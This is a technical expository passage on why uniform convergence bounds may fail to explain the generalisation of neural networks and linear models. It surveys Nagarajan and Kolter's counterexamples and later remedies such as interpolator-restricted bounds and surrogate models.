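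T is the dataset used to train the model and S is the dataset used to test it. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value of B(C) over all choices of C. No two-sided bound that covers the method's typical outputs can be smaller, whether its proof uses norms, covering numbers or Rademacher complexity, so if the tightest bound is close to 1, all the others are too.

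A theorist may leave unlucky datasets out of C, but must leave out the same ones for every model. Hoeffding's inequality is less strict, because the small share of unlucky datasets can differ from model to model.

An artificial example in Nagarajan and Kolter's appendix isolates the problem. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and a fixed rule gives each input its correct label. Given a training set S of m inputs, the learner returns this rule, except that it gives the wrong answer at −x for every training input x. A fresh input has zero probability of landing on one of these m points, so the population risk is 0, as is the training error. But the learned model is wrong on every point in the mirrored dataset S′, which replaces each x in S with −x and labels it correctly. Because the Gaussian is symmetric about zero, S′ is exactly as likely a draw as S.

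For the model trained on S, discarding S′ would remove the conflict with a negligible loss of probability. But every dataset is the mirror image of another, so each is the bad dataset for some model. Removing every conflict means discarding at least one dataset from each mirrored pair, and the discarded datasets together have at least half of the total probability. If δ is below one half, C still contains both datasets from some pair, and the bound is |0 − 1| = 1.

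### Gradient descent on inputs with noise

The same thing happens to a linear classifier that gradient descent trains in the ordinary way. In Nagarajan and Kolter's main example, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. A few signal coordinates equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other D coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 32/D each, so the squared length of the noise vector is about 32. The classifier's score for an input is w₁ · (signal) + w₂ · (noise), and its answer is the sign of the score. The weights start at zero, and one gradient step on each example leaves them at

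w₁ = 2m·u and w₂ = Σ yᵢ · (noise of example i)

The noise weights are therefore a sum of the noise vectors in the training set, each multiplied by its label.

Suppose D = 1024m and we multiply each score by the correct label, so that a positive number means a right answer. The signal contributes 2mu · 2u = 4m/m = 4. For a training example, w₂ also includes that example's own noise, and the dot product of the noise with itself contributes its squared length, 32. The other examples' noise is independent of it and contributes a random amount with variance 32 × 32m/D = 1.

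| Point | Signal | Its own noise in w₂ | Other examples' noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets a new example wrong only if the random term falls more than four standard deviations below zero, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. It gets every training example right, but would get them all wrong if their noise were negated. Negating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so the negated dataset is as likely as the original.

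To finish the proof, Nagarajan and Kolter look for a training set S that meets four conditions: S is in C, its negated version is in C, the classifier trained on S has a low population risk, and that classifier mislabels every point in the negated version. Each of the first three conditions fails with probability at most δ, and the last with probability at most 2δ/3. So at least 1 − 4δ of all training sets meet all four conditions, which is 96% for δ = 0.01. Any one of these sets makes the bound at least 0.99997. The formal theorem requires a larger D, roughly 1,152·m·ln(6m/δ), because its proof uses looser inequalities.

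Every classifier in this theorem's proof has a population risk of about 0.00003. The proof does not rely on a model that memorises its labels and then fails on new data, and the theorem does not show that the reached set contains bad models.

A standard norm bound fails on this example. The weights have length √(4m + 32m) = 6√m, and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the formula for linear classifiers gives a Rademacher complexity of 6√m × 5.7/√m, or about 34. Dividing by the margin of 36 gives a complexity of about 0.94 for the error rate. The bound on the gap is twice that, about 1.9, but the gap can never exceed 1. More data doesn't help, because the norm grows with the sample size, as it did in the MNIST experiments. Finding another property of the noise weights that marks out a smaller set wouldn't make a two-sided bound work, because the theorem already covers bounds that use the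 smallest possible set.

Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that the guarantee still fails if a training example counts as correct only when its score exceeds some larger margin, or if the bound gives each model its own number, such as one proportional to the length of its weights. A per-model bound fails because most of the models individually have a bad dataset in C. Setting the noise weights to zero produces a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but in this example no uniform bound extends that result to the original classifier. A set chosen after seeing the data, such as the visited set, could still work if it left out the models for which the actual training set is the bad one.

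In the example, the error on new data rises as m grows with D fixed, because more noise accumulates in w₂. This looks unrealistic, and Nagarajan and Kolter attribute it to the classifier receiving a perfectly clean signal. If the classifier had to estimate the K signal coordinates from imperfect data, it would make an additional error of order √(K/m). With enough noise coordinates, this term would dominate, and the total error would fall as m grows.

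The result is also compatible with the classical theorem that a class of yes/no classifiers is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds for it. In that theorem, "learnable" means that some method comes close to the class's best error on every possible source of data, whereas the example concerns a single source. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the reached set in their example is not learnable in that sense. They describe a source that puts half of its probability on m mislabelled points. Some classifier in the set fits this source almost perfectly, but any method given only m examples will probably miss a quarter of the mislabelled points and have an error of at least 1/16.

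The linear example needs many more noise coordinates than training examples. Another example uses an infinitely wide network in which gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. The number of noise coordinates it needs grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of training examples. The hidden units apply an exponential function, so an input's score depends mostly on the training examples nearest to it. To build the bad dataset, Nagarajan and Kolter keep each example's noise and reverse its signal and label. The noise makes the altered example resemble the original, so the network gives it the original's label, which is now wrong.

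### Two spheres and an ordinary network

Nagarajan and Kolter then tested whether a network trained in the usual way shows the same behaviour on data without noise coordinates. They drew points uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1. The task was to tell which sphere a point came from. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units, and they trained it with SGD on 4,096 to 65,536 examples until it classified 99% of them with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as m^−0.5, where m is the number of training examples, so four times as much data about halved it.

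To make the bad dataset, they moved each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and switched its label. Points spread uniformly over one sphere are spread uniformly over the other after this move, so the new dataset has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, even with more than 60,000 points, although it wasn't trained to. The rest of the argument is the same as before, except that the misclassification is shown by experiment instead of proved.

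Two-dimensional slices show how this can happen. Near each training point, the decision boundary bulges far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. Near fresh points, the boundary is irregular but mostly stays between the spheres. Fresh points tend to miss the bulges because random points in high dimensions are usually far apart. A moved point lies 0.1 from the training point it came from, while two random points on the unit sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

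Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, published a smaller version with 500 dimensions, radii of 1 and 1.2, and 10,000 hidden units. The error on the moved points was again at or near 100%. But when Nagarajan and Kolter gave the outer sphere a radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the argument no longer applied. They also note that the network no longer misclassifies all of the bad dataset when the training set becomes too large for the network's width and the input dimension.

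They offer what they call a "(very) informal" reply for the wider spheres. The boundary may still have bulges too small to reach the other sphere. Theorists rarely know the exact source of their data, so they prove bounds that hold for a whole family of sources. Such a family might include two spheres close enough together to fit inside the bulges, and the bound would have to be large enough for those too. However, this is an argument against bounds that cover many sources, while the reached set belongs to one.

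From these examples Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a fit that generalises because it is simple on a large scale. The fit would also have microscopic fluctuations that depend on the training set, and these would make uniform convergence fail. In a very wide network, which behaves much like a linear model, the weights would split into a simple part that determines most predictions and a part that holds meaningless traces of the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that earlier bounds for compressed or randomised networks may have been good because compression and randomness suppress those traces.

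There is little evidence that real networks behave this way. The argument needs an operation that turns a typical dataset into an equally typical one that the trained network gets wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter found one for Gaussian noise and for spheres, but gave none for natural images. Flipping photographs left to right, for example, leaves their distribution roughly unchanged, but a good classifier usually still recognises them. The gap between training and fresh examples is also much larger for the linear classifier than for their MNIST networks. The linear classifier's average score is 36 on training examples and 4 on fresh ones. On MNIST, the gap between the average training and test margins was much smaller than 10 for large training sets, and shrank as m^−0.33.

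### The same failure in regression

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) proves a matching result for linear regression with noisy labels. The loss is the squared error, which can exceed 1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a huge number of "junk" coordinates that don't affect the label. The label depends on the signal plus random noise of variance σ², so no model can have a population risk below σ².

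They study the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. As the number of junk coordinates and then the number of examples go to infinity, its population risk falls to σ², provided that the total variance of the junk grows more slowly than the sample size. The training error is 0, so a uniform bound on the gap between training error and population risk can prove this only if it also falls to σ². Zhou and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that the tightest two-sided bound over the reached set is at least 3σ².

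The case with no signal shows where the 3 comes from. If we negate all the inputs in a training set and train on the result, the interpolator predicts yᵢ for −xᵢ. It is linear, so it predicts −yᵢ for xᵢ. Each prediction on the original dataset is wrong by 2yᵢ, and the average squared error is about 4σ². The population risk is close to σ², so the difference is about 3σ². Negated inputs are as likely as the originals, so discarding a small fraction of datasets doesn't help, just as in the classification examples.

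The theorem covers many interpolators besides the minimum-norm one, including the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Even the interpolator whose weights are nearest to the true ones, by the sum of absolute differences, has the same problem if its risk approaches σ². The conclusion is weaker than Nagarajan and Kolter's, though. A bound of 3σ² cannot show that the method is the best possible, but it could still show that the method has learned something if most of the variation in the labels comes from the signal. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues proved that the two-sided bound grows without limit over a ball just large enough to contain the minimum-norm interpolator.

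### Why the failure may be harmless

In each of these examples, a good model does badly on an unlucky dataset. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that such failures do not matter for showing that a method predicts well, which requires ruling out only bad models that look good on the training data. In their view, Nagarajan and Kolter showed that uniform convergence cannot prove that a method predicts poorly, which people seldom want to prove. Zhou and colleagues similarly call the failure in their own theorem "not a particularly concerning failure mode".

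The failure disappears if the absolute value is removed from the definition. In the linear example, nearly every classifier that training produces has a population risk of about 0.00003. Training error cannot be negative, so their population risk exceeds their error on any dataset by at most about 0.00003, and the one-sided bound over the reached set is nearly perfect.

This success means very little, because for an interpolator (a method that always fits its training data), a small one-sided bound over the reached set is equivalent to good generalisation. Suppose that an interpolator's population risk is at most ε on all but a fraction δ of training sets. Let C contain exactly the training sets on which the risk is at most ε. Then C has probability at least 1 − δ, and every model in the reached set has risk at most ε, so the one-sided bound is at most ε. This proof assumes the good generalisation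 that the bound is supposed to explain. Conversely, a one-sided bound of ε over the reached set guarantees that an interpolator's risk is at most ε.

A theorist can prove uniform convergence and deduce that the method works, or do the reverse. Zhou and colleagues describe the choice as "essentially one of viewpoint", but only the first order explains why the method works. It requires describing the set without mentioning population risk, for example by a limit on the norm of the weights, and then proving that training ends up inside the set and that every member satisfies the one-sided bound.

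When a method works, a two-sided bound over the reached set can still fail, and a one-sided bound over it holds automatically. Any explanation of why the method works therefore has to come from how the set is described, so a somewhat larger set with an independent description may be more useful than the smallest possible set. This changes the case for a smaller set, which rests on the assumption that the reached set is ideal and that theorists use larger sets only because they can describe them.

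### Whether existing proofs can be one-sided

Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, but they reply that nobody has the tools to prove such bounds separately. In its post on the paper, Locus Lab calls one-sided uniform convergence "only a hypothetical entity" at present.

If the linear example is run on a computer, rounding leaves finitely many models, so a union bound applies. The theorem implies that the two-sided version, √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ), is at least 0.99997 for any set H of models that contains the method's outputs. The one-sided version only lacks the extra ln 2, so it is practically the same number and also vacuous. The sharper bound for interpolators, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, really is one-sided, but the same count of models makes it about 2. Dropping the absolute value therefore isn't enough if the proof still counts models.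 Zhou and colleagues did obtain a one-sided guarantee in their regression problem, by a different method that considers only models with zero error.

PAC-Bayes bounds look like another exception. They concern a random choice of model from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data, and they charge for its distance KL(Q‖P) from a distribution P fixed beforehand. If a is the average training error of a model drawn from Q, and b is its average population risk, the bound has the form

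a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (m − 1)

The left-hand side is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart in either direction, so if the right-hand side is small, a and b must be close. Researchers usually simplify the inequality to a one-sided bound on b − a.

Theorists use two main methods to get from a random choice of models to the single trained network. They can add the amount by which the randomness changes the error, or they can choose Q so that the random changes never use up the network's margins. In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that in the linear example the first method gives a bound of at least about 0.22 and the second gives a bound of nearly 1. They suspect, but have not proved, that no other method avoids the problem. A bound near 0.22 would still be informative, since guessing has an error of 0.5. The proofs also don't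 apply to the guarantee for the random choice itself, which has given useful numbers for some real networks.

### Bounds that depend only on the learned model

Bartlett and Long studied bounds on how far the minimum-norm interpolator's population risk exceeds the lowest possible risk. Each bound may depend in any way on the learned model, the number of examples and the confidence level, but on nothing else. It must hold for a broad range of data sources, and it must not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. They proved that every such bound is sometimes very loose. For some unremarkable sources with Gaussian inputs, the interpolator's excess risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, yet for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

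The proof compares two data sources that lead to the same learned models. One has only 2m possible inputs. About 1.39m random draws from it contain roughly m different inputs, and about 35% of the 2m inputs appear exactly once. For each of those inputs, the interpolator reproduces a single noisy label. When the same input appears again with fresh noise, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance, so the interpolator predicts poorly however large m is.

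The other source has continuously distributed inputs, so they never repeat. The interpolator depends on the labels of a repeated input only through their average, and Bartlett and Long adjust this source's label noise to match the effect of that averaging. Training on about m examples from this source then gives the same distribution of learned models as training on the source with repeats. But a fresh input from this source never coincides with a training input, and the interpolator predicts well. A bound computed from the learned model must be large for the source with repeats, so it is also large for the source without them. The sample sizes, 1.39m and m, differ, which is why the theorem needs its condition about growing samples.

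The objection about harmless failures does not apply here, since these are upper limits on the risk of a model that predicts well. The result also holds whether or not the bound comes from uniform convergence. But the theorem is not about the reached set. A bound designed for one known source may not hold for a source with repeated inputs, whereas a bound that depended on the training data itself might account for the repeats.

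Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, extended the study of limits on generalisation bounds to those that do depend on the training set. They wanted to explain why several complexity measures had predicted generalisation surprisingly badly in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, where Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every combination of training method and data source. They proved that for overparameterised models, no bound computed from the training set and the learned model is uniformly tight.

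Their main numerical result concerns a class that can give any labels to some set of d inputs, when the training set has at most d/2 examples. At least half of the d inputs then never appear in training. Suppose that a random rule labels all d inputs, and compare two methods:

- One method happens to have the true rule as its default and outputs it whenever it fits the data. Its population risk is 0.
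- The other picks a random rule among those that fit the data. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its risk is about 1/4 or more.

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, and the training set and learned model together look statistically the same in both cases. The best possible estimate of the risk is therefore midway between the two true risks, which leaves it wrong by about 1/8.

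A complete description of the training method helps to bound its risk on some sources, but not on all. Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound for a method is tight on two families of sources if the method learns one well, cannot learn the other, and can receive much the same data from both. In an example with 11 possible labels, the method's risk is always either 0 or 10/11. For methods with a built-in preference for some of the possible rules, no estimate comes within 0.45 of the true risk more than 60% of the time, while choosing 0 or 10/11 by coin flip would succeed half the time. The rules come from modular arithmetic and may look artificial, as Gastpar and colleagues admit, but some networks can learn the two-label version with SGD.

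Gastpar and colleagues say that bounds for a particular method on a particular kind of data can still be tight, and they recommend that researchers work on these bounds and state their assumptions openly. The reached set is defined for such a combination of method and data, so this result supports the basic idea of restriction and counts against bounds that are claimed to be accurate everywhere. Gastpar and colleagues also concede that bounds may not need to be uniformly tight, since it is often easy to check whether a bound is tight on a given trained network.

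### Whether the paper ended this line of theory

Some commentators regard Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 paper as the end of attempts to explain deep learning with uniform convergence. In their view, experiments with random labels had already shown that bounds over the whole class fail, and the paper showed that bounds based on norms of the trained network fail too. Any successful theory would therefore have to avoid taking the worst case over a set of models.

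The norm bounds that grew with the sample size support part of this, but they are only particular bounds. The theorem establishes the general conclusion only for two-sided bounds, in examples where every model generalises. Someone who wants to limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data can accept the theorem and keep looking for a proof of a one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter claim less than these readers do. Their title uses the words "may be unable", and they limit their proofs to the settings they study.

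The commentators' claim about method is better supported. In a proof that counts models or measures how well they fit random signs, microscopic fluctuations count as real complexity even when they don't affect performance on new data. To keep uniform convergence, a theorist therefore needs either a proof that is one-sided from the start or a set whose description leaves the fluctuations out.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether explanations of this kind apply to practical neural networks. They cite five papers with negative results, including those by Nagarajan and Kolter and by Gastpar and colleagues, and six with positive indications.

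## Proofs that a better chosen set succeeds

A two-sided bound over the reached set fails because the set contains models that get some typical training sets wrong. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by covering only the models that fit the actual training set perfectly. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) instead proves uniform convergence for a substitute model and bounds the difference between the substitute and the trained model. Both approaches work for linear regression, and parts of them extend to simple networks, but neither yet explains why ordinary deep networks generalise.

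### Why low norm and zero training error work together

In the regression problem of Zhou and colleagues, each signal coordinate has variance 1, the huge number of junk coordinates have a total variance of λ, and the label noise has variance σ². With so many junk coordinates, the junk parts of any two inputs are almost exactly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about λ. To change its prediction on one training example by r, a model can therefore add a multiple of that example's junk part to its weights. This adds r²/λ to the squared length of the weights and hardly changes the model's predictions on other training examples or on new ones.

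The minimum-norm interpolator memorises the noise in the n training labels using junk weights, which have a squared length of about σ²n/λ. Its signal weights are the same as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) would find from the signal alone. They approach the true weights as n grows, if λ grows more slowly than n.

A limit on the length of the weights isn't enough to guarantee a small gap. A ball that contains this interpolator also contains models in which wrong signal weights account for much of the length. Their squared error is of order n/λ on both training data and new data, and the two errors can differ by a fraction of order √(λ/n). The gap is then of order √(n/λ), which grows without limit. For n = 10,000, λ = 100 and σ² = 1, the gap is around 10, ten times the noise variance. Requiring zero training error isn't enough either, because with enough junk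 weight a model can memorise the labels whatever its signal weights are.

The two conditions together bound the population risk. Suppose one of an interpolator's signal weights is wrong by s, which adds s² to its population risk. The interpolator also needs junk weights that cancel the resulting error on all n training examples, and these add about s²n/λ to its squared length. If its length is at most α times the minimum, its squared length exceeds the minimum squared length by at most (α² − 1)σ²n/λ, so s² is at most (α² − 1)σ². Its population risk is then at most σ² + (α² − 1)σ² = α²σ².

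Theorem 4.1 of Zhou and colleagues shows that this limit is exact. As the number of junk coordinates goes to infinity, followed by n, the expected worst gap among interpolators at most α times as long as the shortest one approaches α²σ². An interpolator 10% longer than the shortest therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ². Allowing for longer interpolators is useful because training rarely finds exactly the shortest solution, except in linear regression.

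The theorem avoids circularity even at α = 1, where the set contains only the trained model, because the proof starts from a different model, the interpolator with the lowest population risk, which nobody could find without knowing the data source. Zhou and colleagues calculate its length and risk, show that every interpolator of at most that length has a risk approaching σ², and only then conclude the same for the minimum-norm interpolator. They define the set by length because gradient descent from zero finds the shortest interpolator. Anyone can also check a model's length and training error without knowing its population risk.

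This is a weaker kind of uniform convergence than the one that fails, because the set depends on the training data. Zhou and colleagues reply that the weaker kind has long been standard, because textbook guarantees for problems that some model solves perfectly also cover only models with zero training error.

### A general bound for Gaussian inputs

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that, well beyond their own example, every interpolator of length at most B has a population risk of at most about B² times the average squared length of an input, divided by n. Earlier work by Srebro and colleagues implied a bound of this form, but with an extra factor of up to 200,000·log³(n). The bound can show that a method approaches the lowest possible risk, σ², only if this factor is 1, since even a factor of 2 would guarantee no better than 2σ².

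Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the formula for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where the label is a linear function of the input plus independent noise. Their main theorem covers any bounded, closed set K of linear models fixed before the data arrive. It measures K by its Gaussian width, which, once the input's covariance is taken into account, is

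W(K) = E_x [ max over w in K of |w · x| ]

Here x is a random input, so W(K) is the average, over inputs, of the largest prediction that any model in K makes. With high probability, every interpolator in K has a population risk of at most about W(K)²/n, plus terms that vanish in the cases of interest. For a ball of radius B, W(K) is at most B times the root-mean-square length of an input, which gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues guessed.

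The proof uses the Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces the large random matrix of training inputs with two random vectors. In the simpler problem, an interpolator with population risk R can exist only if some model in K has a squared inner product of at least about nR with one of these vectors. The width limits that inner product, so R can't be much more than W(K)²/n.

This explains benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and its risk still approaches the lowest possible value. The theorem lets a theorist set aside k input directions with large variance, at a relative cost of order √(k/n). Let T be the total variance in the remaining directions and w* the true weights. Koehler and colleagues show that some interpolator has a length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Using this length as B gives a risk of at most about

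(σ + ‖w*‖·√(T/n))²

The risk approaches σ² if k/n and ‖w*‖·√(T/n) both go to zero and the remaining variance is spread over many more than n directions. The effective number of these directions is T² divided by the sum of their squared variances, which equals d when all d variances are equal. The conditions therefore require a few strong directions to capture the true rule and a great many weak ones to absorb the noise. Bartlett, Long and two colleagues had found nearly the same conditions by analysing the minimum-norm interpolator directly. The new proof also shows that other low-norm interpolators do well, which is evidence that low norm explains the success.

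The theorem also works for other ways of measuring length. Koehler and colleagues used it to show that the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights can approach the lowest possible risk despite noisy labels. But their example requires the number of coordinates to grow faster than exponentially in n.

These results are consistent with Bartlett and Long's theorem about bounds that depend only on the learned model, because those bounds cannot use the fact that the training error is zero. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extended the approach to regularised linear regression, where training error need not be zero. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2022) extended it to other losses and to labels that no linear model can reproduce, again for Gaussian inputs. The restriction to Gaussian inputs may matter,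 because *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) includes a counterexample to the idea that other inputs always behave like Gaussian ones.

### How loose the bound is with random features

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, measured how much restricting the set to interpolators helps in a random-feature model, which is closer to a neural network. The model has one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random initial values, so training adjusts only the output weights. It is nonlinear in its inputs but linear in its trained parameters.

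They compared three quantities: the largest one-sided gap over a norm ball, the largest population risk among interpolators in the same ball, and the actual risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. They set the ball's squared radius to a fixed multiple of the smallest squared radius that contains an interpolator, and used a multiple of 1.5 in their plots. The table shows how each quantity changes when a very wide network is trained on 100 times as many examples, once the training set is already large compared with the input dimension. The last two rows count only the risk above the noise variance.

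| Quantity | Noisy labels | Noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm needed to fit the data | 100 times larger | about the same |
| Bound over the norm ball | 10 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| Bound over interpolators in the ball | about the same | 100 times smaller |
| Actual risk | 100 times smaller | 10,000 times smaller |

With noisy labels, the norm-ball bound becomes vacuous, but restricting it to interpolators makes it useful again. The restricted bound levels off above the noise variance, while the actual risk keeps falling towards that variance. Koehler and colleagues point out that the choice of ball may cause this gap. In the junk-feature regression, allowing 1.5 times the minimum squared norm would by itself raise the worst risk to 1.5σ², however large n is. The gap might disappear if the ball shrank towards the minimum norm.

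In the noise-free column, the actual risk falls by a factor of 100 with 10 times as much data. The interpolator bound takes 100 times as much data to fall by the same factor, and the norm-ball bound takes 10,000 times as much. Even a bound that goes to zero can therefore greatly overstate how much data a method needs.

Yang and colleagues obtained these rates by fitting straight lines to their exact formulas on a logarithmic scale. Their theorem assumes two technical properties of random matrices that they expect to hold but did not prove.

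### Classifiers with nearly the largest margin

For classification, the counterpart of the shortest interpolator is the maximum-margin classifier. When the weights have length 1, a classifier's margin is the smallest product of score and correct label across the training examples. The maximum-margin classifier makes this margin as large as possible. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier.

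In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) studied a close variant of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Each input is the label, +1 or −1, times a fixed signal vector of length 1, plus noise in the other d − 1 directions. A classifier that uses only the signal has a margin of 1. Another classifier memorises the data by adding up the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This second classifier has a margin of about √(dσ²/n), where σ² is the noise variance in each direction.

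Suppose that the memorising classifier has a margin of 2 and that d = 1,000n. The maximum-margin classifier is then one part signal to two parts memorised noise. The table compares this mixture with two others, using the approximation that different noise vectors are perpendicular.

| Signal weight | Memorising weight | Training margin | Share of the maximum | Score on a fresh example, times its label |
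|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 100% | 0.45 ± 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 89% | 0 ± 0.06 |
| −0.45 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 60% | −0.45 ± 0.06 |

All three classifiers get every training example right. On fresh examples, the first is almost always right, the second does no better than guessing, and the third is almost always wrong. Memorised noise makes up most of the training margin but has little effect on a fresh example, because the fresh example's noise is nearly perpendicular to the training noise. Glasgow and colleagues proved that every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum must contain enough of the signal to generalise, whereas a classifier with half the maximum margin may not generalise.

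Ordinary margin bounds are proportional to some power of 1/margin, so they change little between 60% of the maximum margin and 100%, even though the error on new data falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

The third classifier also weakens one-sided bounds. Training would produce it if the signal pointed the other way, so a theorist who doesn't know the signal's direction needs a set that works for both sources. That set must contain models like this one, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Glasgow and colleagues proved that any one-sided bound over such a set is nearly vacuous. Their result goes beyond Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, which applies only to two-sided bounds, but it requires one set to cover two opposite sources. The set reached for a single source does not have to include the harmful classifiers.

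Glasgow and colleagues do not count their guarantee as uniform convergence, but it is similar in form to Zhou and colleagues' guarantee because it covers every model that meets a condition on the actual training set.

Glasgow and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. The signal lies along one of two perpendicular lines, and the label indicates which one, so no linear classifier can solve the problem. Each hidden unit outputs zero for a negative input and raises a positive one to a power between 1 and 2. The standard unit, called a ReLU, uses the power 1. For that power, the proof does not establish any noise level at which near-maximum-margin networks generalise and uniform convergence fails. The theorem also assumes that training finds a solution with nearly the maximum margin. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do this for networks, and they leave open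 what happens when it doesn't.

### Replacing the trained model with a surrogate

Negrea and colleagues did not restrict the set to interpolators. They introduced a surrogate, Q, which is a model or a random choice of models linked to the trained model h. With R for population risk and R̂ for empirical risk, the expected gap splits into three parts:

E[R(h) − R̂(h)] = E[R(h) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + E[R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

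The middle term is the surrogate's generalisation gap, which uniform convergence can bound if the surrogate comes from a suitable set. The other two terms are the differences in population risk and in training error between the trained model and the surrogate. A surrogate for an interpolator usually fits the training data less well but has a smaller gap.

For linear regression, their surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator trained on the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. It predicts the noise-free label of every training example, so its error on the actual labels is the average squared noise, about σ². Its population risk also approaches σ² under the conditions for benign overfitting, and Negrea and colleagues proved that the gap between this risk and the training error goes to zero uniformly over all such surrogates. The last term of the decomposition is then about σ²,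 and the middle term vanishes. The first term, the extra risk from memorising the noise, also vanishes if the noise is spread over enough directions, so the trained model's risk approaches σ². Negating the junk coordinates no longer creates a bad dataset, because the surrogate has no memorised noise to reverse.

This proof uses uniform convergence only for the part of the model that learned the signal. Explaining why memorising the noise does so little damage is harder and still requires a direct calculation with random matrices. This is even clearer in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. Removing its noise weights leaves a classifier that is always right and has no generalisation gap, so the first term accounts for the trained classifier's entire risk, about 0.00003.

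The surrogate also requires noise-free labels, which nobody has when training a model, so it is a tool for proofs that treat the data source as known. Koehler and colleagues add that the surrogate doesn't identify low norm as the reason for good generalisation or predict how other low-norm interpolators perform. An early version of the paper claimed the regression result under slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected version uses the same conditions as Bartlett, Long and their colleagues.

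When there is no label noise to remove, a surrogate can discard part of the training data instead. Negrea and colleagues showed this on a version of the mirrored-dataset example with bit strings as inputs. The learner is wrong only on strings that are a training string with every bit flipped. To build the surrogate, they discard the first k bits of each training string and average over the classifiers that the learner would have produced if those bits had been redrawn at random.

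This averaging leaves the expected population risk unchanged, so the first term is zero. But the surrogate gets the opposite of a training string wrong with probability only about 2^−k, so the opposite strings no longer form a bad dataset. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits each, forgetting 20 bits bounds the expected gap at about 0.014.

Negrea and colleagues warn that extreme choices of surrogate don't help to prove a bound. Forgetting all the data gives a fixed surrogate with no expected gap, but its average training error equals the population risk that the theorist wants to bound. Forgetting nothing gives back the trained model. In the bit-string example, the right amount to forget was easy to find because the learner's mistakes were known in advance.

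### A remedy for the two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter had suggested that a trained network might split into a clean part that generalises and a noisy part that breaks uniform convergence. The clean part would be a natural surrogate. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021), Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann looked for such a split in the spheres example. They studied infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared error, whose output after training has an exact formula.

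The formula explains why the network misclassifies every moved point. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to the units' inputs or to the output), multiplying the input by 1.11 multiplies the output by 1.11. If the network outputs the correct label, +1, at a training point on the inner sphere, it outputs +1.11 when that point moves straight out to the sphere of radius 1.11, where the correct label is −1. Similarly, if the network is correct at a training point on the outer sphere, its output stays negative when that point moves straight in to the inner sphere, where the correct label is +1.

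A bias at the output breaks this proportionality. For radii 1 and 1.11, the output at an inner point moved outwards becomes 1.11 − 0.11b, where b grows with the initial size of the bias and with the number of training examples. The answer becomes correct once b exceeds about 10.1, or about 9.1 for points moved inwards. Accuracy on the moved points should therefore jump from zero to the share that were moved inwards, and then to 100%. Experiments on 100-dimensional spheres showed these jumps at the predicted sample sizes. A larger initial bias had the same effect without more data, and also worked in an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

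Bachmann and colleagues had less success finding a clean part of the network's function. They split the function into components, using the eigenvectors of the matrix that describes how the network relates the training inputs to one another. The component most relevant to the task classified both the training and test points perfectly on its own, but it got the moved points wrong when the training set was small. No other combination of components did better. A function simple enough to look clean can therefore still fail on the bad dataset.

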